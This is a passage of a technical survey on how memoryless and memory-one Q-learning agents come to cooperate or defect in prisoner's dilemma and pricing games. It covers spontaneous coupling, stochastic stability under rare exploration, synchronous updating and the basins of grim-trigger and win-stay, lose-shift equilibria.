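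Whether Q-learners without memory learn to cooperate depends on the payoffs and on the settings of the algorithm. Moriyama, Nakase and colleagues (2017), in *The resilience of cooperation in a dilemma game*, gave a condition on both that helps such agents cooperate, after earlier work had found cooperation difficult for them. Banchio and Mantegazza varied the growth factor g of the shared pool, with an exploration rate of 0.1, a learning rate of 0.05 and a discount factor γ of 0.9. The agents' value estimates all started above 2g/(1 − γ), the value of permanent mutual cooperation, which is 36 for g = 1.8. The pairs learned to defect only if g was low. At high g they mostly cooperated, but every so often the estimate for cooperating fell below the one for defecting and both agents switched to defection. The estimate for defecting then dropped almost at once, and both went back to cooperating.

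We need to explain why g matters even though defection is dominant for every g between 1 and 2, and what drives the cycles if the agents cannot retaliate.

### Two flows that meet at a tie

With two epsilon-greedy agents, the possible estimates fall into four regions, one for each pair of preferred actions. Inside a region the choice probabilities are constant, so the ODE is linear and easy to solve. It is harder to analyse at the boundaries, where an agent's two estimates tie and its choice probabilities jump.

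Banchio and Mantegazza first assume that Alice and Bob start with identical estimates. The ODE then keeps them identical, which leaves two regions and two variables. With g = 1.8 and ε = 0.1, each agent plays its preferred action 95% of the time. If both prefer cooperating, cooperation earns 0.95 × 3.6 + 0.05 × 1.8 = 3.51 on average and defection earns 3.71, so

dQ(C)/dt = 0.95 [ 3.51 + γQ(C) − Q(C) ]

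dQ(D)/dt = 0.05 [ 3.71 + γQ(C) − Q(D) ]

If both prefer defecting, the equations are

dQ(C)/dt = 0.05 [ 1.89 + γQ(D) − Q(C) ]

dQ(D)/dt = 0.95 [ 2.09 + γQ(D) − Q(D) ]

Defecting earns 0.2 more than cooperating in both regions, as it should in a prisoner's dilemma. The factors in front cause the problem, because the agents learn about their preferred action 19 times as fast as about the other.

Suppose the two estimates tie at Q, and let v = (1 − γ)Q, the constant reward per round that would justify this estimate. The speeds on the two sides of the tie are then:

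| | Speed of Q(C) | Speed of Q(D) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Both prefer cooperating** | 0.95 (3.51 − v) | 0.05 (3.71 − v) |
| **Both prefer defecting** | 0.05 (1.89 − v) | 0.95 (2.09 − v) |

If v is above about 3.50, both flows point towards the tie, so the gap between the two estimates shrinks whichever action the agents prefer. A trajectory that reaches the tie therefore cannot leave it and slides along it. The standard way to describe this sliding, due to Aleksei Filippov, is to take a weighted average of the two flows, with the weights chosen so that both estimates change at the same rate. Banchio and Mantegazza interpret the weights as the fractions of time that the agents spend preferring each action.

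For v between about 2.10 and 3.50, trajectories cross the tie from the defecting side to the cooperating side. Below 2.10, the flows point away from the tie on both sides, so agents who initially prefer defection continue to do so.

The sliding stops at v = 3.509. There, the estimate for defecting rises at a speed of 0.010 while the agents prefer cooperating and falls at 1.35 while they prefer defecting. These movements cancel if the agents prefer defecting 0.7% of the time, so they prefer cooperating 99.3% of the time, even though cooperating is dominated.

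For general g and ε, this cooperative rest point lies at

v = 1 + g + √[ (g − 1)(g − 1 − εg + ε²g/2) ]

It exists only if the exploration rate is below

1 − √( (2 − g)/g )

where the expression under the first root reaches zero. Below the threshold, some symmetric starting points lead to the cooperative rest point and the others to one where both agents prefer defecting. Above it, all of them lead to defection.

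| Growth factor g | Exploration threshold | Time preferring cooperation at ε = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 0.18 | 86% |
| 1.5 | 0.42 | 97% |
| 1.8 | 0.67 | 99% |

A larger g helps cooperation because it shrinks the gain from a lone defection, so the estimate for defecting rises more slowly. It also makes the payoff from joint defection fall further below that estimate, so the estimate drops faster. The thresholds are high for this literature, which usually sets ε to 0.1 or less. The discount factor affects neither the threshold nor the time shares, because it enters only through v. In Banchio and Mantegazza's simulations, the formula's prediction was close to the share of time that the agents preferred cooperating.

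### Spontaneous coupling

Banchio and Mantegazza call the mechanism behind the rest point "spontaneous coupling". With their learning rate of 0.05 and discount factor of 0.9, all four estimates are about 35.1 near the cooperative rest point for g = 1.8.

While both agents cooperate, exploration makes Alice defect about once in 20 rounds. Each time, she earns 3.8 and her estimate for defecting rises by about 0.015. Eventually this estimate passes her estimate for cooperating, and she starts to defect by preference. Bob now earns only 1.8 when he cooperates. His estimate for cooperating falls by about 0.09 per round, so he soon defects too.

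Joint defection gives each agent a payoff of 2, far below its estimate for defecting, so that estimate falls by about 0.08 per round. One round of joint defection therefore cancels the gains from about five lone defections, which took about 100 rounds to accumulate. The estimates for cooperating hardly change, because the agents rarely cooperate, and they still reflect the period when both cooperated. Both agents therefore return to cooperation at nearly the same time, before either has learned how little it gets from cooperating with a defector.

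The agents explore independently, and neither responds directly to the other's choices. Their estimates move together because each agent's payoff depends on both actions, and this is enough to produce the cycles. The cycles are not specific to the epsilon-greedy rule. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that, for a broad family of learning rules and any prisoner's dilemma, some range of learning rates for the two actions produces a rest point at the tie. The important condition is that agents learn at different speeds about the action they prefer and the one they neglect.

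### When the agents start apart

The formulas above assume that both learners have identical estimates, which two real learners never have for long. Without that assumption, the ODE has four variables and all four regions matter. Banchio and Mantegazza find chaos in this case, with an example in which the distance between two trajectories that started almost together grew by 20 orders of magnitude.

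The cooperative rest point disappears because an agent that defects alone has no incentive to return to cooperating. Suppose both agents are at v = 3.51 and only Alice starts to prefer defecting. She earns 3.71 while Bob still cooperates, so her preference grows stronger until Bob switches too. The dynamics would push both agents back to a tie from all four regions only if v exceeded about 3.72. No action earns that much on average, so the estimates would keep falling until the agents left the tie.

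The cycles therefore persist as the learning rate goes to zero. But in a long trajectory, the agents spent over 90% of their time in a small square around the state where both were indifferent. The symmetric analysis thus describes the motion incorrectly, though its time shares are roughly right. The evidence for this is numerical. The step from the sliding solution to actual learners also rests on simulation, because Banchio and Mantegazza's limit theorem does not cover ties.

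In *Spontaneous coupling of Q-learning algorithms in equilibrium*, Conjeaud (2023) lets the two agents explore at different rates. He proves that coupling disappears if one agent always acts at random, or if one never explores while the other does. Coupling remains possible if neither explores. At moderate exploration rates, the agents in his simulations again alternate between joint cooperation and joint defection.

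Conjeaud then asks which exploration rates the agents' owners would choose if each wanted the highest long-run payoff. As long as coupling lasts, an owner gains from more exploration because their agent defects more often while the other cooperates. But too much exploration can end the coupling, which lowers both owners' payoffs. It is a Nash equilibrium for neither agent to explore, and every Nash equilibrium involves coupling, so competition over exploration rates would not remove it.

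### If exploration becomes rare

Xu and Zhao (2024) predict the opposite in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (August 2026 version). They keep the learning rate fixed and let the exploration rate go to zero, as in the analysis of the stag hunt. They prove that only the Nash state is stochastically stable in a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma and price competition in which the cheaper firm takes the whole market.

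Without exploration, many states are permanent. For g = 1.8 and γ = 0.9, two agents will always cooperate if each has an estimate of 36 for cooperating and a lower one for defecting. Exploration disturbs these states gradually. If Alice's estimate for defecting starts at 20, each lone defection moves it 5% of the way towards 3.8 + 0.9 × 36 = 36.2. The estimate passes 36 after 86 such defections, however far apart they are, because it doesn't change between them.

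In the Nash state both agents defect, with estimates of 20 for defecting and 1.8 + 0.9 × 20 = 19.8 for cooperating. If Alice alone tries cooperating, she earns 1.8, as her estimate implies, so her estimates don't change. Bob's estimate for defecting rises briefly and then returns to 20. The agents can start to leave the Nash state only if both explore in the same round, so for very small ε it is much harder to leave than a cooperative state.

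It remains to show that single explorations can carry the agents all the way to the Nash state, since they might just lead from one cooperative state to another. Consider a stretch in which only Bob happens to explore:

1. Bob's experiments raise his estimate for defecting until he prefers it.
2. Alice's estimate for cooperating falls until she defects too.
3. Joint defection lowers her estimate for defecting. If it drops below her estimate for cooperating, she goes back to cooperation.

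Each time Alice stops defecting, her estimate for defecting is lower than when she started. It was above her estimate for cooperating when she started and is below it when she stops, and the estimate for cooperating does not change while she defects. Her estimate for defecting cannot fall below 20, because the reward for defecting is always at least 2. Once that estimate is no longer inflated, she defects for good, and so does Bob. To ensure that this takes finitely many steps, Xu and Zhao assume that the agents store their estimates with finite precision, as any computer does.

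With many possible prices, the same argument explains a pattern that looks like an endless cycle. Two sellers undercut each other until one reaches a low price whose payoff it has overestimated. That price earns less than estimated, and both sellers return to higher prices. Although the prices repeat, each round of undercutting and rebound makes the estimates less inflated.

Xu and Zhao extend a line of work that began in 2007 with Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak, who assumed a learning rate of one. Dolgopolov (2024), in *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, allowed other learning rates and found a closed-form relationship between the learning rate and the payoffs that determines whether agents learn to cooperate or defect as they stop experimenting. Xu and Zhao explain that agents in his analysis can learn to cooperate if they explore by the softmax rule.

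State-dependent mistakes are a problem here, as in the stag hunt. With g = 1.8 and γ = 0, a cooperator whose estimate for defecting has fallen to 2 expects to lose 1.6 by defecting, while a defector in the Nash state expects to lose only 0.2 by cooperating. At a temperature of 0.1, the cooperator defects with a probability of about one in ten million, and the defector cooperates with a probability of about 12%. Softmax exploration, which Xu and Zhao's assumptions exclude, can therefore protect cooperation in a way that epsilon-greedy exploration cannot.

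### How long cooperation lasts

In an actual run both agents explore. Exploration starts the moves towards the Nash state, but it also undoes them by restoring the inflation. When Alice tries defecting during a cooperative phase, the term γ max Q in the update makes her estimate for defection include future rewards that she expects from cooperating. This estimate can therefore approach 36.2, although permanent joint defection is worth only 20.

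Xu and Zhao model this as a random walk with L steps to the Nash state. Each step corresponds to an exploration, which moves the agents one place forward with probability p, one place back with probability q, and otherwise leaves them where they are. The expected number of steps from the far end is

L/(p − q) + q/(p − q)² × [ (q/p)^L − 1 ]

for p ≠ q. With p = 0.3, q = 0.2 and L = 20, this gives 180 steps, and doubling the length to 40 gives 380. If we exchange p and q, the same lengths take about 100,000 and 330 million steps. The waiting time grows linearly with the length if the drift p − q is positive and exponentially if it is negative.

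To connect the walk with the algorithm, Xu and Zhao split each update into two parts:

α [ r + γ max Q − Q(a) ] = α(1 − γ) [ r/(1 − γ) − Q(a) ] + αγ [ max Q − Q(a) ]

The first part updates the estimate using the reward. The second is zero when the agent plays its preferred action, so it matters only during exploration, when it raises the explored action's estimate towards that of the preferred action. In the model, the first part's weight, α(1 − γ), determines the length of the walk, and the second part's weight, αγ, determines the drift.

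A higher discount factor reduces the first weight and increases the second. This makes the walk longer and its drift less favourable, so the waiting time grows super-exponentially. Lowering the learning rate reduces both weights, which lengthens the walk but improves the drift, so its effect on the waiting time is less obvious. At a discount factor of 0.75, the waiting time first rose as the learning rate fell, then dropped sharply when the drift turned positive, and then rose again. At discount factors of 0.5 and 0.25, it rose throughout.

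These estimates come from a market with two sellers and 100 possible prices, where Xu and Zhao set ε to 10⁻¹⁰ and skipped the uneventful rounds between explorations. They measured time in units of 1/ε rounds, the average interval between one agent's explorations. When both sellers explored at random, the average wait ranged from about 260 units to 6 billion, depending on the two weights, and 7% of the settings took too long to measure. When only one seller explored, the longest average wait was 140,000 units. The random walk fitted most of these waits well and also predicted new simulations outside the range used to fit it. However, it is a summary of the process, and Xu and Zhao did not derive its probabilities from the Q-learning rule.

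The prisoner's dilemma behaves similarly. The wait increases sharply with g, because the agents gain less from defecting and so have less incentive to move towards the Nash state. At g = 1.4, a higher learning rate always shortened the wait, while at g = 1.6 its effect was again non-monotonic. With a learning rate of 0.005 and ε = 10⁻⁵, the agents eventually settled on defection even at g = 1.87, where a lone defector earns only 0.13 more than the 3.74 from mutual cooperation.

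### Comparing the two predictions

The theorems are compatible because they take different limits. Banchio and Mantegazza's theorem covers a finite time span and Xu and Zhao's covers an infinite one, so the learners could cooperate throughout the finite span and still stop cooperating later.

At ε = 0.1, though, a simpler reason for the difference is that the Nash state is not hard to leave. Two agents who prefer defecting both cooperate by accident about once in 400 rounds. For g = 1.8, each such accident raises both agents' estimates for cooperating by 0.08 or 0.09, and the gap to the estimate for defecting is about 0.2. Three accidents in quick succession are therefore enough to make both agents prefer cooperation. At ε = 10⁻⁵, the same accident happens once in 40 billion rounds, and between accidents each agent cooperates alone about 200,000 times, which wipes out the gain. An exploration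 rate of 0.1 is too high for stochastic stability to be a good guide to this game.

Xu and Zhao tested Banchio and Mantegazza's formula in simulations with other settings. They ran each simulation for 500/(αε) rounds, which is 100,000 at the original settings, and measured how often the agents preferred cooperating in the last fifth of the rounds.

| Change in the simulation | Predicted effect on cooperation | Observed effect |
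| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploration rate from 0.1 to 10⁻⁵ | More cooperation, starting from lower g | Less cooperation for g up to 1.6, and hardly any below that |
| Discount factor from 0.99 to 0.01 | None | Much less cooperation for g up to 1.6 |
| Learning rate from 0.05 to 0.005, at ε = 10⁻⁵ | None, and a closer fit to the formula | Cooperation only from g of about 1.8 |

The first result is strong evidence that the formula fails when exploration is rare and the learning rate is not small. In the ODE, the agents' estimates respond to average exploration, so two identical agents switch to defection together. In a real run with ε = 10⁻⁵, one agent switches first, and the effects usually unfold before the other explores again. The agents' estimates therefore diverge, which the symmetric analysis rules out.

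The second result matters more for ordinary settings, because ε stays at 0.1. Noise is a likely cause. The discount factor drops out of the ODE, but it still affects how far one reward moves an estimate relative to the estimate's size. One reward moves the per-round value v of the preferred action by a fraction α(1 − γ) of the surprise. That fraction is 0.0005 at γ = 0.99 and about 0.05 at γ = 0.01, so the agents with γ = 0.01 have much noisier preferences at the same learning rate.

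The third result is weaker evidence than it seems. The ODE is accurate only if the agents explore many times while their estimates barely change, which requires a learning rate well below the exploration rate ε. Even after the reduction from 0.05 to 0.005, the learning rate is 500 times as large as ε. The result shows that a small learning rate is not enough, but it does not test the limit in which Banchio and Mantegazza proved their result. A run with ε = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.0005 would test it.

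Xu and Zhao argue that spontaneous coupling among these agents only looks like cooperation and is actually caused by exploration, which restores inflated estimates. In the prisoner's dilemma at ε = 0.1, their account and the spontaneous coupling account seem to describe the same events. Lone defections inflate the estimate for defecting, joint defection deflates it, and the neglected estimate for cooperating brings both agents back to cooperating. The accounts differ on whether each cycle also brings the agents closer to permanent defection, which depends on how rare exploration is.

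Many simulations let exploration fade during the run, a case neither theorem covers. If exploration stops early enough, mutual cooperation is as permanent as mutual defection, and the result depends on the agents' state when exploration stops.

### Updating all actions at once

So far the agents have updated asynchronously, changing only the estimate for the action they just played. Under synchronous updating, an agent changes all its estimates every round, using the reward each action would have earned against the partner's actual choice. Both analyses predict defection under synchronous updating.

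In the prisoner's dilemma this takes one line. Both estimates now change at the same rate and receive the same term γ max Q, which cancels when we subtract one equation from the other:

d[Q(D) − Q(C)]/dt = (2 − g) − [Q(D) − Q(C)]

The gap moves towards 2 − g, which is 0.2 for g = 1.8, whatever the partner does and wherever the agents start. Spontaneous coupling cannot occur, because the estimated value of cooperation no longer stays at an outdated level from when rewards were higher.

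Banchio and Mantegazza prove the general version for games in which every player has a dominant strategy. An agent that learns at equal rates about all its actions ends up preferring that strategy, even if its opponents use other algorithms, provided that they keep trying all their actions. If the strategy is strictly dominant, the opponents don't need to keep trying all their actions. Xu and Zhao prove that when agents in their class of games learn at equal rates about all their actions, they can settle only in the Nash state, even without exploration, so reaching it no longer depends on rare mistakes and long waits.

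The difference appears in a market where two sellers with no costs each charge 0.5 or 2. The cheaper seller serves the whole market, and they share it if they charge the same. Each earns 1 if both charge 2 and 0.625 if both charge 0.5, while a seller who undercuts earns 1.25 and leaves the other with nothing. Banchio and Mantegazza find that sellers who update asynchronously and never explore can stay at the high price forever. With synchronous updating, every starting point leads to the low price.

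For this, the agents need enough extra information to work out what the other action would have earned. A market operator can supply it, and Banchio and Mantegazza characterise the least feedback an operator would have to give bidders in auctions where honest bidding is a dominant strategy. Frequency-adjusted Q-learning also equalises the average learning rates, but with epsilon-greedy exploration it requires a small learning rate α. At α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, dividing α by the rarer action's probability of 0.05 would give that action an effective learning rate of one, so each new observation would replace the old estimate.

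Synchronous updating does not always make markets more competitive. Xu and Zhao cite simulations by Francesco Decarolis and colleagues in which it reduced competition in an auction with three unequal bidders, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. That game has several equilibria, so ruling out dominated actions does not determine the outcome. Which equilibrium each kind of updating selects is still an open question.

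## Q-learners that remember the last round

Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma sees both actions from the last round and keeps separate Q-values for each of the four possible outcomes. Unlike Q-learners without memory, these players can retaliate and forgive, so a cooperative strategy can be an equilibrium. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, so we need to predict which one the learners reach and how long they stay there.

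### Sixteen strategies and three equilibria

The game has four states, one for each possible outcome of the last round: both players cooperated, only Alice did, only Bob did, or neither did. Alice has an estimate Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, eight in all, and her strategy is the action she prefers in each state. Each player therefore has 2⁴ = 16 possible strategies, which gives 16² = 256 strategy profiles.

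Yuki Usui and Masahiko Ueda, and Janusz Meylahn and Lars Janssen, found that this game can have three symmetric equilibria:

| Strategy of both players | After both cooperated | After one defected | After both defected | Rounds of mutual cooperation at ε = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Always defect** | Defect | Defect | Defect | 0.25% |
| **Grim trigger** | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | 2.5% |
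| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | 82% |

Under grim trigger, cooperation lasts about ten rounds before a player explores. Cooperation then resumes only when both players cooperate by accident in the same round, which happens about once in 400 rounds. Under win-stay, lose-shift, an accidental defection leads to one round of mutual defection, and then both players cooperate again. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) point out in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* that only this third equilibrium supports robust cooperation.

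Tit-for-tat, where a player copies the partner's last action, is not an equilibrium. If Bob plays tit-for-tat, his next action depends only on what Alice just did. Her best response therefore depends only on her own last action, but tit-for-tat would have her copy Bob's last action.

To see how learners move between strategies, suppose that g = 1.8, γ = 0.9 and there is no exploration, and that Alice always defects while Bob plays grim trigger. After mutual cooperation Bob cooperates, so Alice can earn 3.6/(1 − 0.9) = 36 by cooperating from then on. If she defects, she gets 3.8 once and 2 in every later round, worth 3.8 + 0.9 × 20 = 21.8. In the other three states Bob defects, so she does better by defecting too. Alice's best response is therefore to play grim trigger as well, while Bob's best response to her current strategy is to always defect.

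If only Alice switches, they reach the grim-trigger equilibrium, and if only Bob switches, they reach mutual defection. If both switch at once, they exchange strategies. We can draw a graph with the 16 strategies as nodes and an arrow from each to its best response. A symmetric equilibrium is a strategy whose arrow returns to itself. The graph shows which strategies the players can move to, but in this example the outcome depends on who switches first.

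### Learning from long batches

To find out who switches first, we have to follow the estimates, which requires an averaging method for games with several states. Barfuss, Donges and Kurths (2019), in *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games*, derived one by letting agents learn in batches. The agents play K rounds without changing their behaviour. Each agent then updates its estimates once, using the average error over all the rounds in which it took action a in state s:

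Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × average of [ r + γ × (estimated value of the next state) − Q(s, a) ]

As K goes to infinity, the averages become expected values and the process becomes deterministic. Unlike in the ODE limit, time stays discrete and α need not be small.

Expected values can replace averages only if play mixes faster than the players learn. Each batch must be long enough that the share of rounds spent in each state no longer depends on where the batch began, and that play visits the states often enough for accurate averages. This can take a long time when both players' strategy is to always defect. At ε = 0.1, they both cooperate by accident once in 400 rounds, and Alice cooperates again in the next round one time in 20. She therefore sees the result of cooperating after mutual cooperation only about once in 8,000 rounds, and at ε = 0.01 only about once in eight million. If Bob's strategy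 changes between these observations, her estimate combines results from play against different strategies.

Averaging over visits also removes the factor P(a), which Goll and colleagues restored for ordinary Q-learning. A learner that updates after every round may therefore behave differently from this limit.

Barfuss and colleagues applied the method to softmax learners in games with two states and found rest points, cycles and chaos. In one game, a modified prisoner's dilemma, players earn most by taking turns exploiting each other. Q-learners that started slightly away from even mixing came close to taking turns if the discount factor was high enough, but those that started exactly at even mixing never did. They left the comparison with the random learning process to later work, so their results do not show how much the noise in finite batches matters.

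### Noise from finite batches

Barfuss and Meylahn made that comparison in the prisoner's dilemma with memory. Write R for the payoff from mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for a lone defector and S for its partner. They set R = 1 and P = 0, with T = 1.5 and S = −0.2 in one version and T = 1.25 and S = −0.25 in another. Their agents use Expected SARSA, a variant of Q-learning that replaces max Q with the average estimate under the agent's own exploratory behaviour. They measured how often both agents ended up at win-stay, lose-shift:

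| How agents update | Share at win-stay, lose-shift |
| --- | --- |
| Jump straight to the best response | At most 1.6% |
| Deterministic limit with small steps | At most 40–50% |
| Finite batches of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds | Over 80% |

The first figure is 1/64 for the most favourable payoffs and settings, which follows if two of the 16 strategies lead to win-stay, lose-shift and both players must start from one of them. The second comes from 250 random starting points per setting, with a discount factor of 0.99 and α and ε below about 0.1. For the third, Barfuss and Meylahn ran 1,000 simulations with α = 0.3, ε = 0.1 and the same discount factor. The share at win-stay, lose-shift rose steadily and passed 80% after about 100,000 rounds. Agents that updated after every round needed about a million.

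The comparison is inexact because α = 0.3 lies outside the range where the deterministic limit does best. At that learning rate, more than half of the starting points lead to mutual defection without noise, so a closer comparison would probably show more than a doubling. With batches of 1,000 to 10,000 rounds, the share also came close to 100% after two million rounds at many combinations of α and ε.

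Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that win-stay, lose-shift withstands noise better than the other two strategies, since the shares at those strategies first rose and then fell. Only the decline of always defecting supports this, because their stability condition rules out grim trigger at these settings. At ε = 0.1, grim trigger can be stable only if the discount factor is below about 0.90 for the first payoffs and 0.93 for the second.

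The noise comes from estimates that rest on very few rounds. When both players always defect, a batch of 4,096 rounds has about a 60% chance of containing no case where Alice cooperates after mutual cooperation. If there is one, it is often the only one, and it moves her estimate 30% of the way towards whatever happened to follow. The 80% also measures something different from the 40–50%, because it is the share of runs at the equilibrium at a given time, and noise could later move some of those runs away from it.

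### Slower updates and the size of the gaps

Even without noise, smaller steps raised the share at win-stay, lose-shift from 1.6% to as much as 40–50%. In *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026) explain how step size can have this effect in a game small enough to solve. Their agents keep two sets of estimates. One set determines behaviour and stays fixed during a batch, while the other learns the value of each action against the partner's current strategy. After the batch, the agent either moves the first set a fraction α of the way towards the second or, with a fixed probability, skips the update.

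With large enough batches, Q-learners that remember the last round reach an equilibrium with probability as close to one as desired in any weakly acyclic game. A game is weakly acyclic if, from every strategy profile, players can reach an equilibrium by switching to best responses one at a time. The theorem holds for every exploration rate ε between 0 and 1, but "equilibrium" here means that no player gains by switching to another epsilon-greedy strategy with the same ε.

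To calculate basins of attraction, Martucci and colleagues merge the three states with at least one defection into a single state. Each player then has four strategies: always defect, always cooperate, grim trigger, and its reverse, which cooperates only after a defection. This reduces the number of strategy profiles from 256 to 16. It also excludes win-stay, lose-shift, which responds differently to one defection than to two.

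Two thresholds for the discount factor determine the equilibria. For the shared-pool game with growth factor g, their formulas reduce to

lower threshold = (2 − g) / [ (1 − ε)(g − ε(g − 1)) ]

upper threshold = (2 − g) / [ (1 − ε)(2 − g + ε(g − 1)) ]

At g = 1.8 and ε = 0.1, the two thresholds are 0.13 and 0.79. Below the lower threshold, players are too impatient to give up the gain from defecting, and always defecting is the only equilibrium. Between the thresholds, grim trigger is also an equilibrium.

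Above the upper threshold, grim trigger fails because a player gains by cooperating even after cooperation has broken down. Take γ = 0.9 and suppose that two grim-trigger players are both defecting. If Alice cooperates anyway, she loses 0.2 at once, but Bob has a 5% chance of cooperating by accident in the same round. That would restart cooperation, which is worth about 7.6 to her, so the expected benefit is 0.9 × 0.05 × 7.6 = 0.34. She therefore prefers to cooperate in both states. The best response to a player who always cooperates is to always defect, so mutual defection is again the only equilibrium. (The paper's list of contributions describes this range as having only a cooperative equilibrium, but its proposition contradicts that.) At ε = 0.01 the upper threshold rises to 0.97.

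Between the thresholds, the best response to grim trigger is grim trigger, and the best response to the other three strategies is to always defect. If agents jump straight to best responses, they end up at grim trigger from 1/4 of the 16 strategy profiles. In one profile, both agents already play grim trigger. In six others, exactly one does, and these pairs, like Alice and Bob above, have an even chance of ending up at grim trigger or always defect. The total is (1 + 6/2)/16 = 1/4.

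With partial updates, Martucci and colleagues prove that the basin of grim trigger lies between 1/16 and 3/4 for any α. The lower bound is 1/16 because every profile except the one where both players already use grim trigger has some path to mutual defection. The upper bound is 3/4 because the four profiles in which neither player cooperates after mutual cooperation can never reach grim trigger. A player has a reason to cooperate in that state only if the partner does.

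Where the basin falls between the bounds depends on the gaps between the estimates for the two actions. Let Δ be an agent's estimate for defecting minus its estimate for cooperating in some state, and Δ* the value of this gap against the partner's current strategy. Each batch changes Δ to (1 − α)Δ + αΔ*, and for small α this becomes

dΔ/dt = Δ* − Δ

with one unit of time standing for 1/α batches. The agent switches its preferred action when Δ crosses zero.

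Return to Alice, who always defects, and Bob, who plays grim trigger, with g = 1.8, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.7. After mutual cooperation, cooperating is worth 2.39 more to Alice than defecting, because Bob will reward it. Defecting is worth only 0.2 more to Bob, because Alice will defect anyway. If x is Alice's initial gap in favour of defecting and y is Bob's in favour of cooperating, she switches at time ln(1 + x/2.39) and he switches at time ln(1 + y/0.2). Alice is first whenever x/2.39 < y/0.2. If x and y are uniform over the same range, this has probability

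1 − 0.2/(2 × 2.39) = 0.96

so slow updating takes the pair to grim trigger 96% of the time, compared with 50% for full jumps. (If the estimates themselves are uniform, as in the paper's algorithm, the figure is 95%.) A full jump depends only on the sign of Δ*, while a small step is proportional to the distance from Δ*. The player with more to gain from switching therefore tends to switch first.

The same mechanism can favour defection. With T = 1, R = 0.8, P = 0.5, S = 0 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives grim trigger a 2% chance from this starting profile at γ = 0.5 and an 83% chance at γ = 0.95. In simulations of 2,000 runs per setting, the formula was accurate for small α and a good approximation up to about α = 0.5.

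Martucci and colleagues prove only bounds on the size of a basin across all starting profiles. In the shared-pool example with γ = 0.7, the bounds put the basin of grim trigger between 26% and 67%, so slow updating enlarges it at least slightly from 25%. But the upper bound is never below 50%, so the theorem cannot show that slow updating shrinks the whole basin below 25%. The evidence for shrinkage comes from the formula for particular starting profiles and from simulations. The largest increase they report in simulation is close to 150%, from 25% to about 60%.

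Grim trigger is a weak form of cooperation, with both players cooperating in only 2.5% of rounds at ε = 0.1, but the mechanism does not depend on which equilibrium the gaps favour. It could well explain why smaller steps helped win-stay, lose-shift so much in Barfuss and Meylahn's deterministic limit, though nobody has derived the basins of attraction for that limit. The simulations also use exact values instead of finite batches, so they omit the noise that had a large effect in their study.

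### If exploration never stops

*Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) returns to ordinary Q-learning with all four states, an update after every round, and constant α and ε. These agents never settle permanently on one strategy profile, so the natural measure of cooperation is occupation time, the fraction of rounds they spend in each profile. Occupation time also matters in practice when the agents set prices, because the harm to customers depends on how long high prices last.

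As in the stag hunt with rare mistakes, the agents should spend most of their time where it is hardest to leave. How hard it is to leave depends on how large the fluctuations are and how far they have to push the estimates. Meylahn and Schäfer consider only the distance, which they measure by the smallest gap between the two actions' estimates in any state. A random reversal is most likely in the state with that gap.

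For g = 1.8, γ = 0.9 and no exploration, the gap when both players always defect is 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 in every state. Under win-stay, lose-shift, a player who defects after mutual cooperation gets 3.8, then 2 from a round of mutual defection, after which both players cooperate again. The total is 3.8 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 36 = 34.76, compared with 36 from continued cooperation, so the gap is 1.24. It is the same after mutual defection and rises to 1.64 after a one-sided defection. The smallest gap under win-stay, lose-shift is therefore about six times the gap when both players always defect, so cooperation is predicted to dominate.

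In general the two smallest gaps without exploration are P − S for always defecting and R − T + γ(R − P) for win-stay, lose-shift. They are equal at

γ = (T + P − R − S)/(R − P)

and cooperation should dominate above this value. With exploration, the boundary for the shared-pool game is

γ = 2(2 − g) / [ (1 − ε)(2(g − 1) − εg) ]

At ε = 0.1 this is 0.31 for g = 1.8 and 0.85 for g = 1.6. For g = 1.5 it is above 1, so defection should dominate at any discount factor. This is surprising because in the symmetric analysis, Q-learners without memory preferred cooperation 97% of the time at g = 1.5 and ε = 0.1. If both predictions are right, remembering the last round can make learners less cooperative. Simulating both kinds of learner on the same payoffs would test this.

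The boundary is a heuristic. It compares only two of the 256 strategy profiles and does not account for differences in their rewards, and so in the fluctuations those rewards cause. A reversal in one state may also be undone before the agents reach another equilibrium. The theory behind the boundary is also incomplete. Meylahn and Schäfer prove that if α is small enough, the agents keep returning to every profile in which both players use a best response to some strategy. They only conjecture that occupation times converge to values that do not depend on the start. The proof requires α below about 0.0003, even with the largest conceivable gaps and the lowest discount factor in their main simulations, but they simulate values from 0.1 to 0.2.

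The evidence for the boundary therefore comes from simulation. To check that 200 million rounds were enough, Meylahn and Schäfer started runs from ten sets of estimates, including those of each equilibrium, and required the occupation times to agree within five percentage points. They then tested 13,680 combinations of payoffs, learning rates, exploration rates and discount factors, with ten runs each.

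They scored the boundary as a yes-or-no prediction of whether cooperation dominates, using the macro F1 score. The F1 score of an answer combines how often that answer is correct when given with how many of the cases it should cover it actually finds. The macro score averages this over both answers. A perfect rule scores 1, and a rule that always gives the same answer scores at most 0.5. Across most tests the scores were between 0.85 and 0.95, but they depended on the definition of cooperation:

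| What counts as cooperation | Macro F1 score |
| --- | --- |
| Cooperative profiles take up over half the time spent in five common profiles | 0.91–0.92 |
| Mutual defection in less than half of all rounds | About 0.95 |
| Mutual cooperation in at least half of all rounds | 0.6–0.7 |
| Mutual cooperation over half as frequent as under win-stay, lose-shift | 0.7–0.9 |

The five common profiles, which together take up 77% to 90% of the time on average, are the three equilibria and two others. In one of the other two, both players always cooperate. In the second, both cooperate only after mutual defection, so they mostly alternate between defecting together and cooperating together. Grim trigger hardly ever occurs.

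The scores in the third row are low partly because the definition is demanding. At ε = 0.2, even two players who never leave win-stay, lose-shift both cooperate in only 67% of rounds. But near the boundary and beyond it, the agents also spend considerable time in rounds where one cooperates and the other defects, with each taking both roles about equally often. The boundary is therefore a good predictor of when mutual defection stops dominating, but a much poorer one of when mutual cooperation takes over. Meylahn and Schäfer interpret it the same way.

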